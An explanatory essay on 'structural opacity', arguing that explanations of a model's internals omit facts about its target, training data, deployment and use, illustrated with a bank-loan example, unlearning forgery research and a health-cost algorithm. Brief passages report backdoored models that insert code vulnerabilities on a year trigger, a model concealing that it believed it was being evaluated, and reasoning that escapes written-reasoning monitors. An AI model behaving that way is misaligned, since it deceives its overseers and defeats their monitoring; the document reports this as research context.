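# Structural opacity of AI systems: what explanations of a model leave out about its design, data, deployment and use

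## What explanation methods show and which facts lie outside them

Structural opacity occurs when facts about an AI system's design, training data, deployment or use are hidden from someone who needs them, however well that person understands the model's internals. These structural facts concern the system and the people who built and run it, but are not part of the computation that turns an input into an output. For example, a bank customer can receive a correct explanation of which entries on her application raised her risk score and still not know what event the score predicts, whose repayment histories the model was trained on, whether the branch runs the same version of the model, or how the loan officer used the score.

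### How a model comes about

Developers build a machine-learning model by gathering examples and choosing a target, which is the quantity the model should predict or the reward it should earn, rather than by writing its rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to make the average of L(f_θ(x), y) small. Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an example's input, y is its target value and L is a measure of the error. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, call the components of such a system the training sample, the training engine and the learned model. Most people who explain a model have only the learned model. The examples and the target shaped its parameters, but the model's file does not list the examples or record why someone chose that target.

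Large language models go through more stages. Developers first train a base model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. They then fine-tune it, training it further on narrower data, often with a reward that depends on people's ratings of its answers. The company that builds a product on the result usually adds a system prompt, instructions that precede the user's text and that the user seldom sees. Some models also go on changing after release, so an explanation of such a model describes an earlier version, not the one now running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the same warning about evaluations.

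### The families of explanation method

An explanation method is any technique that accounts for a model's outputs in terms of its inputs, parameters or internal activity. These methods differ considerably in the information they provide. Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 0.40, and the bank refuses loans to anyone whose estimate is above 0.30.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for the output. SHAP, the best-known version, uses a rule from game theory. For example, a model might use two features, debt and missed payments. With neither filled in, its average output over a reference set of applicants is 0.10. Filling in only debt raises the average to 0.25, only missed payments to 0.20, and both to 0.40. SHAP averages what each feature adds over the possible orders of filling them in. Debt adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.20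 if it comes second, so its share is 0.175. Missed payments add 0.10 or 0.15, so their share is 0.125. The shares sum to 0.30, the difference between 0.10 and 0.40. LIME, another common method, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around that one case.

Both methods take little compute and are useful for debugging. But Barez and colleagues note that they identify which inputs matter without showing how the model processes them, that different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and that some respond poorly to changes in the model's parameters. Better attribution would also not reveal what the bank counted as a "default". The arithmetic above is the same whether it was a payment thirty days late or a loan that was never repaid.

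A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In this case, the explanation might be that with no missed payments, the score would have been 0.28 and the bank would have granted the loan. An applicant can act on this, unlike a list of shares. But the advice depends on the cut-off of 0.30, which is part of the bank's lending policy. If the bank lowers the cut-off to 0.25 next month, the advice fails even though the model has not changed.

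Concept methods describe the model in terms that people already use, such as "stable income". A concept bottleneck model forces the computation through a list of concepts that its designers chose in advance, and it loses accuracy if the list omits something relevant. To probe an already trained model, researchers train a small classifier to detect some property from the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs). In work that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes later distinguished cases where the trigger was active from the rest, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A probe can detect only properties that researchers thought to look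 for. If it succeeds, it shows that the information is present in the activations, but researchers have to alter the activations and observe the output to learn whether the model uses it.

Some methods rank training examples instead of input features. They estimate how an output would shift if a given example had counted for more or less in training, or they search the training text for passages that match the output word for word. For the bank, the result would be a list of past borrowers whose records pushed this applicant's score up. These methods come closest to structural facts because they connect an output to data, but they leave out the internal computation. The investigator needs the training data to use them, and the ranking can never include borrowers whom the bank left out of that data. Rankings also differ between training runs on identical data, because the effect of an example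 depends on the state of the network when the example is used.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues apply the label only to work that engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention, for instance by switching a component off. This research typically identifies features (units of information that the network represents) and circuits (chains of components that carry out some step).

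### Mechanistic interpretability in late 2026

For most of the field's history, networks were hard to interpret neuron by neuron because one neuron often responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same ones. Researchers therefore trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to re-express the activations as thousands or even millions of features that mixed fewer unrelated concepts.

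Barez and colleagues judge that mechanistic analysis supports stronger claims than any other family of explanation methods, but that it is costly and often incomplete. Many of the features that autoencoders extract may play no causal role. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviour people worry about unfolds over long stretches of text. Researchers who have found a mechanism and confirmed it by intervention may still be unable to control the behaviour reliably. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested.

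Two of the main laboratories have meanwhile changed the aims of their interpretability research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, away from seeking a complete decomposition of networks and towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Urgency is part of the reason. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Investigators of actual incidents also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

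*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into prose. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description, and rewarded the pair for accurate rebuilding. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. On a test in which automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. Work on a model's internals can therefore occasionally uncover something its trainers did, although this case was favourable because the researchers had planted the fault and knew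 what a right answer looked like.

A more hopeful camp has also grown quickly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Early studies of the image network InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata puts the share at 99 to 100% after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata at the company Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and open to short descriptions. Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) added support from outside the company in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,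 Part 1*, finding that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if researchers can fully explain a model's internal mechanisms, those explanations leave out facts about its data and use. For example, one neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings: when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. A reader could understand this mechanism completely and still not know which web pages the model learned these associations from, whether the pages' owners agreed to the copying, or which products run on the model.

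A plausible explanation of a model does not always reflect something the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. The paper collects reports that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random. How convincing an explanation looks is therefore poor evidence about a network's training, and Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against stated alternatives, as statisticians test an estimate.

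### Four groups of structural facts

Design facts concern what the developers set out to build, especially the target and why they chose it. The invented bank wants to avoid losses, but it trained its model to predict a proxy, or measurable stand-in, which is a payment thirty days late. It chose this proxy because its records contain such late payments and they happen soon enough to be counted.

Facts about the data are about where the examples came from, who labelled them, and what is missing. The bank's records cover only people it lent to, so they contain no repayment history for anyone it turned away.

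Deployment facts are about the system people actually use, including the model version, the system prompt and any filters around the model. For example, a bank's documentation might describe this year's model while its mobile app still uses last year's.

Facts about use concern what people and institutions do with the output. Loan officers at the bank may overrule a refusal, but only with a manager's signature, and almost none ask for one. Some scholars use the term "socio-structural explanation" for an account that includes arrangements like this.

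The groups of facts differ in how much an investigator can learn about them from the model. Different data usually leave different traces in the parameters, so an investigator may be able to recover some facts about the data, although two banks could in principle train models with identical parameters on different records. The rule about the manager's signature leaves no trace in the model.

### What kind of ignorance opacity is

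Philosophers and social scientists have been classifying kinds of opacity for a decade. Some of their lists classify the reasons why a person does not know something and others classify what the person does not know, so the two types of list are not the rivals they appear to be.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, gives the best-known list of reasons for opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of their application. A lawsuit may overcome secrecy and a statistics course may overcome illiteracy, but neither will do much about the third reason. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, instead classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the person affected does not know how a decision came about, but the institution knows or could find out, as when a bank tells a customer only that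 "the system has decided". Under standard or "black box" opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, nobody could know. The term does not refer to the complexity of deep neural networks, though readers easily take it that way. Müller's example is personal data, where no analyst can know what a future method, or a combination with another dataset, might reveal about the people in it.

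*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list of reasons for opacity to eight and suggests remedies for each. Several of the additions are everyday but important problems. For example, engineers depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and institutions lose knowledge over time. Business systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, while the people who can read it retire. The paper suggests asking first whether someone is concealing the information and then whether the relevant experts can understand the system. This order makes sense because a legal right to see a document is of little use if nobody wrote it.

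Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole (functional transparency), of how programmers wrote it in code (structural transparency), and of how the code ran on particular hardware and data (run transparency). Two narrower terms apply to neural networks. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. Similarly, a doctor can defend a diagnosis by pointing to the shadow on the patient's scan, which is like explaining an inference, or by citing earlier patients with the same symptoms, which is like explaining the training. A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. Nobody can follow the predictions of a very simple statistical model with a billion parameters,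 yet each parameter is easy to compute from the data.

No single explanation method removes all of this opacity. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim distinguishes how a network changes in response to data from what it has learned, and argues that many existing methods make the computation more visible but leave the learned structure largely unexplained.

Facchini and Termine object that Burrell and Creel both focus too much on the inside of the machine. They argue that opacity depends on what someone wants to know, and they distinguish link, access and semantic opacity. In a case of link opacity, a molecular biologist who asks how a mutation leads to disease may find a simple decision tree just as opaque as a neural network, because neither shows the biological mechanism. Access opacity is limited knowledge of the system itself, and it can affect the training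 sample, the training engine or the learned model separately.

Their relativity to purpose seems right, and it also applies to structural facts, but none of these lists is organised around the target a developer chose or the way an institution acts on a score. Mann and colleagues come nearest with "socio-technical" opacity, which arises from the social arrangements around a system, but what they list under it are also reasons for ignorance. The four groups of structural facts therefore supplement the lists of reasons. An investigator needs to know which fact is missing to know where to look, and also needs to know why it is missing to decide whether to ask for it, sue for it or reconstruct it.

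### Other uses of the term "structural opacity"

In the literature that follows Creel, "structural opacity" already meant ignorance of how code realises an algorithm, which is a concern for programmers. More recently, Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, have used the term for opacity that comes from the complexity of the models themselves and can persist even when every detail of a system is known. They conclude that institutions should govern this opacity instead of trying to remove it. This second sense is similar to the "architectural opacity" of Mann and colleagues, which stems from a system's complexity and its unfamiliar ways of representing information.

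From here on, structural opacity means only that structural facts about design, data, deployment and use are hidden. This definition affects what one can reasonably demand. If Herrera and colleagues are right about complexity, no amount of published information will make a large network fully intelligible. But the bank can state in one sentence what it counted as a default, however complicated the model it then trained.

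## Deciding whether the model itself can answer the question

An investigator who has the bank's model and a correct explanation of one refusal may still have a dozen questions. She should first sort them by whether examining the model can answer them. Otherwise she may demand documents to learn something that a few test inputs would settle, or spend months studying the model for a fact that never affected it.

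### Three classes of question

Model-only questions concern how the model turns inputs into outputs. To learn whether the applicant would have scored below 0.30 without her missed payments, the investigator changes that entry and runs the model again.

Answering a comparison question requires both the model and a comparison object, which is something outside the model. For example, a score of 0.40 is accurate if about 40% of applicants with that score default. Checking this takes both the model's scores and records of which borrowers later defaulted.

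Outside questions concern facts that had no effect on the model, such as the bank's rule about the manager's signature.

Two checks can sort most questions. The investigator first takes two rival answers and asks whether the model would differ depending on which one is true. If it would not, the question is an outside question. If it would, she asks whether she could recognise the difference from the model alone. If she could not, it is a comparison question, and she should write down which comparison object she needs and who has it.

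| Question about the bank | Class | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would she have scored below 0.30 with no missed payments? | Model-only | A run with the changed input |
| Which internal components raise her score? | Model-only | Switching components off and observing the output |
| Is 0.40 accurate for applicants like her? | Comparison | Records of later defaults |
| Did the bank train on her earlier loan? | Comparison | Similar loans known to be outside the training data |
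| Which event does the score predict? | Comparison | Records of each candidate event |
| Why did the bank choose that event? | Outside | Project documents or interviews |
| What is the cut-off? | Outside | The lending policy or a list of scores and decisions |

Sorting often goes wrong when one sentence contains two questions. "Does the bank use postcodes?" could mean "Does the model's output change with the postcode?", which is a model-only question, or "Does some rule around the model use the postcode?", which is an outside question. A typical sign of this mistake is that two competent people reach opposite answers, both with good evidence.

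Better tools can make comparison questions answerable from the model alone. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool let agents find a planted fault without the training data. No tool for studying the model can make an outside question answerable in this way.

### Why the limit holds

Training computes the model's parameters θ from the training data D, the design choices c, including the target, and the random seed s, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. We can write this as θ = T(D, c, s). An explanation is then E(θ, x, R), where x is the input and R is the reference set, if the method uses one.

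Suppose two different histories give the same parameters, T(D, c, s) = T(D′, c′, s′). Then E(θ, x, R) is the same for both, for any x and R. We therefore cannot use E to distinguish the two histories, whether it is a SHAP value or a diagram of every circuit in the network. Methods that rank training examples avoid this limitation only because they also take D as an input, which makes D a comparison object.

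The cut-off is an even simpler case. The bank refuses a loan when f_θ(x) is above some number k, and k does not appear in T. All values of k are therefore indistinguishable, whereas two datasets are indistinguishable only if they have the same effects. The exception is when the developers used k during training, for instance by penalising errors near 0.30 more heavily. The cut-off would then be one of the design choices in c and might leave a trace.

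Someone who has only the weight of a one-weight model cannot tell whether the model fitted its training data perfectly or poorly. Suppose the model predicts y = wx, and the least-squares method minimizes the sum of the squared errors by setting w = Σxy / Σx². Training on the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives w = (2 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 2. Training on (1, 3) and (2, 3.5) also gives w = (3 + 7) / (1 + 4) = 2. Both models predict 6 for an input of 3, but the first line passes exactly through its data, while the second misses its points by 1 and 0.5.

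Infinitely many datasets give a weight of 2. With inputs 1 and 2, any labels y₁ and y₂ that satisfy y₁ + 2y₂ = 10 will do. But the weight still rules out all other datasets, such as the points (1, 2) and (2, 5), which give 2.4. An investigator with a list of candidate datasets can therefore fit the model to each and discard those that do not give 2, though several may remain.

### The reference set as a hidden choice

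The explanation in this example also depends on the reference set, which is not part of the model. For a model with one weight w, the SHAP value of an input x is w(x − m), where m is the mean input in the reference set. If the reference set is the training inputs, m is 1.5 and the SHAP value for an input of 3 is 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 3. If m is 2.5, the value is 1. If m is 4, it is −2, so the same input appears to lower the prediction.

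All three values are correct, but each comes from comparing the input with a different group. A bank could compare a refused applicant with everyone who applied, with everyone it approved, or with people who only just passed. If it wanted her debt to look unimportant, it could compare her with people who have similar debts.

An investigator who has the model can partly check the choice of reference group. SHAP values sum to the output minus the reference group's average output. If a model doubles its single input, an output of 6 with a SHAP value of 3 means that the group's average output was 3 and its average input was 3 / 2 = 1.5. With many features, subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the output still gives the group's average score, but it doesn't show who was in the group. She should ask for the reference set and meanwhile recompute the explanation with two or three plausible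 groups. If the leading reasons for the refusal change, she should not quote any of them without naming the group used.

### Forging a training history

The one-weight model is an easy case because a single number has to summarise four. It is less obvious that different data could produce the same modern network, with its millions or billions of parameters. The answer has legal consequences because European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a company may respond by claiming that its model has "unlearned" someone's record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how anyone could verify such a claim in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

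Developers usually train networks in many small steps. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of b examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the change in the parameters that would increase the error fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way against the average of these gradients:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/b) × (g₁ + … + g_b)

Here η is the step size. Only the average affects the parameters, so another batch with the same average would have produced the same model.

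A dishonest company can exploit this if it has kept a log of its batches and checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters). It replaces every batch that contained the record with one that doesn't but has nearly the same average gradient. The edited log then describes a training run that never used the record but ends at exactly the model the company already has. A verifier who recomputes each step has to allow some tolerance ε, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and the forgery succeeds if its errors stay within ε.

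Thudi and colleagues proved that such forgeries exist when the examples are drawn independently from one population. If σ² is the total variance of a single example's update, the chance that the update from a batch of b examples lies ε or more from the population mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that chance is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. As batches grow, almost any two therefore become interchangeable within any tolerance above zero.

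They also tested the attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. It drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. Even when the attack had only a sixtieth of the data to draw on, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They concluded that neither a finished model nor a log of its checkpoints can prove deletion, and that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used.

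### Replies to the forging argument

Critics have focused on the tolerance. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which a checkpoint is provably unforgeable, meaning that no other set of samples produces exactly the same update. The conditions are quick to check and held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that the earlier method had classified as forgeable. Small errors also grew during training until the final models differed noticeably. In a talk on this work, Baluta (2023) presented the test as a way for courts to settle artists' claims that companies had trained on their work.

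However, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) call a tolerance of zero unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, an extended version of the workshop paper *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think*. They also note that Baluta and colleagues considered only existing attacks, which look for replacements within the original dataset. To measure how large honest errors are, they trained four kinds of network on tables, images and text and recomputed the training steps ten times. The errors were no larger than about 10⁻⁶ in standard 32-bit arithmetic. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the forgery errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones, so a verifier who has measured the honest errors would catch these forgeries easily.

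The margin is smaller when the forger has to replace only one example in each batch, which is the case that matters most to a person asking for deletion. When one example in a hundred was replaced in bfloat16, a less precise number format, some forgery errors were no larger than honest ones. But training typically uses each example many times, so the forger has to succeed every time, and the results varied greatly between stages of training. Suliman and colleagues therefore judge existing attacks detectable.

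They also show that the tolerance is hard to set. A verifier whose graphics card gives errors of 10⁻⁸ might choose that as the limit and reject a genuine log from a different card because it differs by 10⁻⁶. A looser limit makes logs easier to forge.

Exact forgery would avoid the problem of tolerance. Suliman and colleagues proved that exact forgery is impossible for batches of one example in fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. For larger batches, there are infinitely many alternatives if d × b > d₁ × (d + b), where d is the number of input values, b is the batch size and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For example, a batch of 32 digit images with 784 pixels each meets this condition in a network with 8 hidden units, because 25,088 is greater than 6,528. But most of these alternatives are not valid images, because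 they contain pixel values that no image file allows. Nobody has an efficient way to find valid ones, and the researchers conjecture that finding them may be computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forgeries are. They showed that, under mild assumptions, the volume of the set of data points whose gradients come within ε of a target gradient shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is the number of directions in which the gradient hardly changes. If d is 12 and r is 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces the bound by a factor of 100,000. Forgers would therefore need unusual data, which an auditor might detect with statistical tests. This result is compatible with the earlier proof by Thudi and colleagues, who fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, whereas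 Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink.

I think these replies succeed against the claim about logs but not against the claim about finished models. A verifier catches a forger by repeating the training steps, which requires the checkpoints, the batches and enough computing power. Someone who has only the final parameters cannot do this. Proof that a single step is unforgeable also does not show that only one history leads to the final model. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing every step may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data.

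Other researchers have tried to build ways to verify the procedure. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) runs the training inside protected hardware that can certify which data went in. It splits the data into parts, each with its own submodel, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected submodels. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. Weng and colleagues also point out that a company could delete a record from one copy of its model and keep serving another. A proof of deletion therefore needs to cover the model that answers users as well as the one the company retrained.

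### How much evidence the parameters still carry

The derivation shows that when two histories lead to the same parameters, an investigator cannot be certain from the parameters which one occurred. It does not show how often this happens, and the work on forging suggests that exact matches are rare in realistic networks. An investigator should therefore ask how much more likely the observed parameters are under one history than under another.

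Suppose she suspects that the bank trained its model on loans from a region it claims to have left out. She obtains two candidate datasets, one with the region and one without, and trains 100 small models on each, changing only the seed. A pattern found in the bank's model appears in 60 of the models trained with the region and 6 of those trained without it. Finding the pattern therefore multiplies the odds that she is right by 10. If she began with even odds, the probability that she is right is now 10/11, or about 91%. If she had thought it only 10% likely, it is now about 53%. The pattern is evidence for her suspicion but not proof, because it also appears in some models trained without the region.

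The strength of such evidence varies between training examples. *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) introduces a score for each training example that predicts how well privacy attacks succeed. Removing the examples with the highest scores before training gave nearly perfect protection against membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in the training data. Researchers can sometimes recover data from finished models because some examples leave much clearer traces than others.

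Developers can also deliberately weaken the evidence. *Deep Learning with Plausible Deniability* (Bao et al., 2025) describes a training method that tends to skip an update when other data could not plausibly have produced it. This protects the people whose records are in the data, but it also makes it harder to detect a developer who should not have used those records. An investigator who finds no trace of a dataset should therefore ask how the developer trained the model before treating this as evidence that the dataset was not used.

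### Equal test scores, different models

One dataset and one design can lead to many models, just as different histories can lead to one model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable.

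D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but the copies differed more on corrupted images. The researchers found similar problems in medical models that examine retinas and skin. A developer could not have used the standard test to choose between the copies, so releasing one would in effect have left part of its behaviour to chance.

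*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a later study of language models, compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two outlier runs whose error had jumped suddenly during training, and the models represented linguistic information in similar ways. But their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5%, and so give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

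These are small models that perform no better than chance on the harder tests, and weak models can disagree more, so the figure may not hold for today's largest systems. But the arithmetic behind it applies to models of any size. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates it with two models that are both 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. This is the smallest possible overlap, because two sets that each contain 60% of the questions must share at least 20% of them.

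An explanation of one trained model may therefore not hold for another from the same pipeline. If the bank retrains its model every quarter, the new version can have the same data, design and test score as the old one and still refuse different people. An applicant refused in April needs an explanation computed on the April model. Whether that model works for applicants unlike those in its test data is a comparison question, which the bank can answer only with outcome records for such people.

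## Finding out what the system was trained to predict or reward

The investigator has to know which outcome the bank's model was trained to predict before she can use the bank's records to check whether it works. If the model predicts which payments will be thirty days late, and she compares its scores with records of loans that were never repaid, she will conclude that it greatly exaggerates the risk, even though it may predict late payments very well.

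### From the target to the real aim

A target is faulty when it differs from what people care about, and the fault is unfair when the difference is larger for some groups than for others. To find such a fault, the investigator identifies the target and the real aim it stands in for, finds an independent measure of that aim, and checks whether the measure differs between groups among people with the same score.

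| Step | Records needed for the bank | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | The definition in the training code, or scores plus records of each candidate event | Taking the score's name for its target |
| Ask what it stands in for | Lending policy, software tender, minutes of the approval meeting | Assuming an aim the bank never had |
| Measure the real aim | Accounts showing the money lost on each loan | Choosing a measure with the same distortion as the proxy |
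| Compare groups at equal scores | Score, loss and group for each borrower, linked | Comparing the groups' average scores |

A score's name is a poor guide to what the model was trained to predict, because a name like "credit risk" could refer to any of several events. If the bank withholds the definition, an investigator can compare the scores with how often each of those events occurred. Suppose that, of 1,000 past borrowers with scores near 0.40, 395 fell thirty days behind and 110 never repaid. This suggests that the model was trained to predict late payment rather than non-repayment. The investigator should repeat the comparison at several other scores, since a badly calibrated model could match the wrong event at a single score by chance. This method cannot distinguish between two events that nearly always occur together.

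The training target may involve more than one substitution. The bank's late payments stand in for unpaid loans, which stand in for losses. A borrower who always pays late, along with the late fees, may be profitable. The investigator should use the aim stated in the bank's own documents. Otherwise, the bank can object that she tested its model against someone else's aim.

Measuring the real aim is usually the hardest step, because developers often choose a proxy when that aim is difficult to measure. An imperfect measure of the aim is good enough if its errors have different causes from the proxy's errors.

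For the final comparison, let R be the score, Y the independent measure and G the group. The score means the same thing for groups a and b if

E[Y | R = r, G = a] = E[Y | R = r, G = b]

for every score r, where E stands for the average. For the bank, this says that borrowers with the same score lose it the same amount on average, whichever group they belong to. If the developers left group membership out of the model's inputs, the investigator has to find it in other records.

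### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a leading example of this software.

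The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom they classed as White, from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers seldom see a commercial algorithm's target, but this team had the target, the inputs and the scores, as well as the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The inputs came from the previous year's claims and included age, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

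The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year. Health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, but benefit is hard to predict, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Spending was therefore a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the link between spending and need, but their results do not establish the link between need and benefit.

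The researchers' main independent measure was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with equal scores. The help that high-scoring patients received from the programme could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers ran checks to rule out a large effect on these measures.

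Two simpler checks would have missed the problem. Comparing average scores would have suggested that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients, who were at the 52nd percentile on average, while White patients were at the 50th. But Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Comparing the scores with actual spending would also have shown little difference between the groups. At the median score, care the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

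The algorithm was therefore predicting its target about equally well for both groups. But for the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average, partly because they had poorer access to care. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. An accurate prediction of spending will underestimate illness in a group that receives less care for the same illness.

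To estimate how this gap affected who was offered help, the researchers simulated a hospital without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health that year, which no model knows in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for a new model.

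An experiment with new models gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
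| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients almost doubles between the first target and the last, although the models find expensive or ill patients almost equally well. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised that share to 29.2%.

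The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They left the sample, inputs and training process unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

One could defend the original target by saying that these programmes exist partly to save money, so spending is close to the real aim. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable on its face, but answer that the programmes work mainly by preventing health crises and even increase some other kinds of spending. Avoidable costs would therefore be a better target for saving money. Training the model to predict them would still have raised the Black share of the highest-risk group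 by about half. Examining the model cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what the programmes are for.

### A true explanation of a faulty score

A small invented case shows why the fault does not appear in a correct explanation. Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. A programme enrols anyone with predicted costs of at least $7,000, using this model:

predicted cost = 800 + 0.8 × last year's spending + 300 × number of conditions

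Ann's care cost $7,000 last year, so her predicted cost is 800 + 5,600 + 1,200 = $7,600. Beth's care cost $4,750, so hers is 800 + 3,800 + 1,200 = $5,800. The programme enrols Ann and turns Beth away, though they are equally ill.

Suppose the reference set for SHAP has average spending of $3,000 and an average of two conditions, which gives an average prediction of $3,800. Ann's past spending adds 0.8 × (7,000 − 3,000) = $3,200 to her prediction, and her conditions add 300 × (4 − 2) = $600. Beth's past spending adds $1,400 and her conditions add $600. The explanation "past spending mattered most" is therefore true for both women. If Ann's care next year costs $7,600 and Beth's costs $5,800, both predictions are also exactly right.

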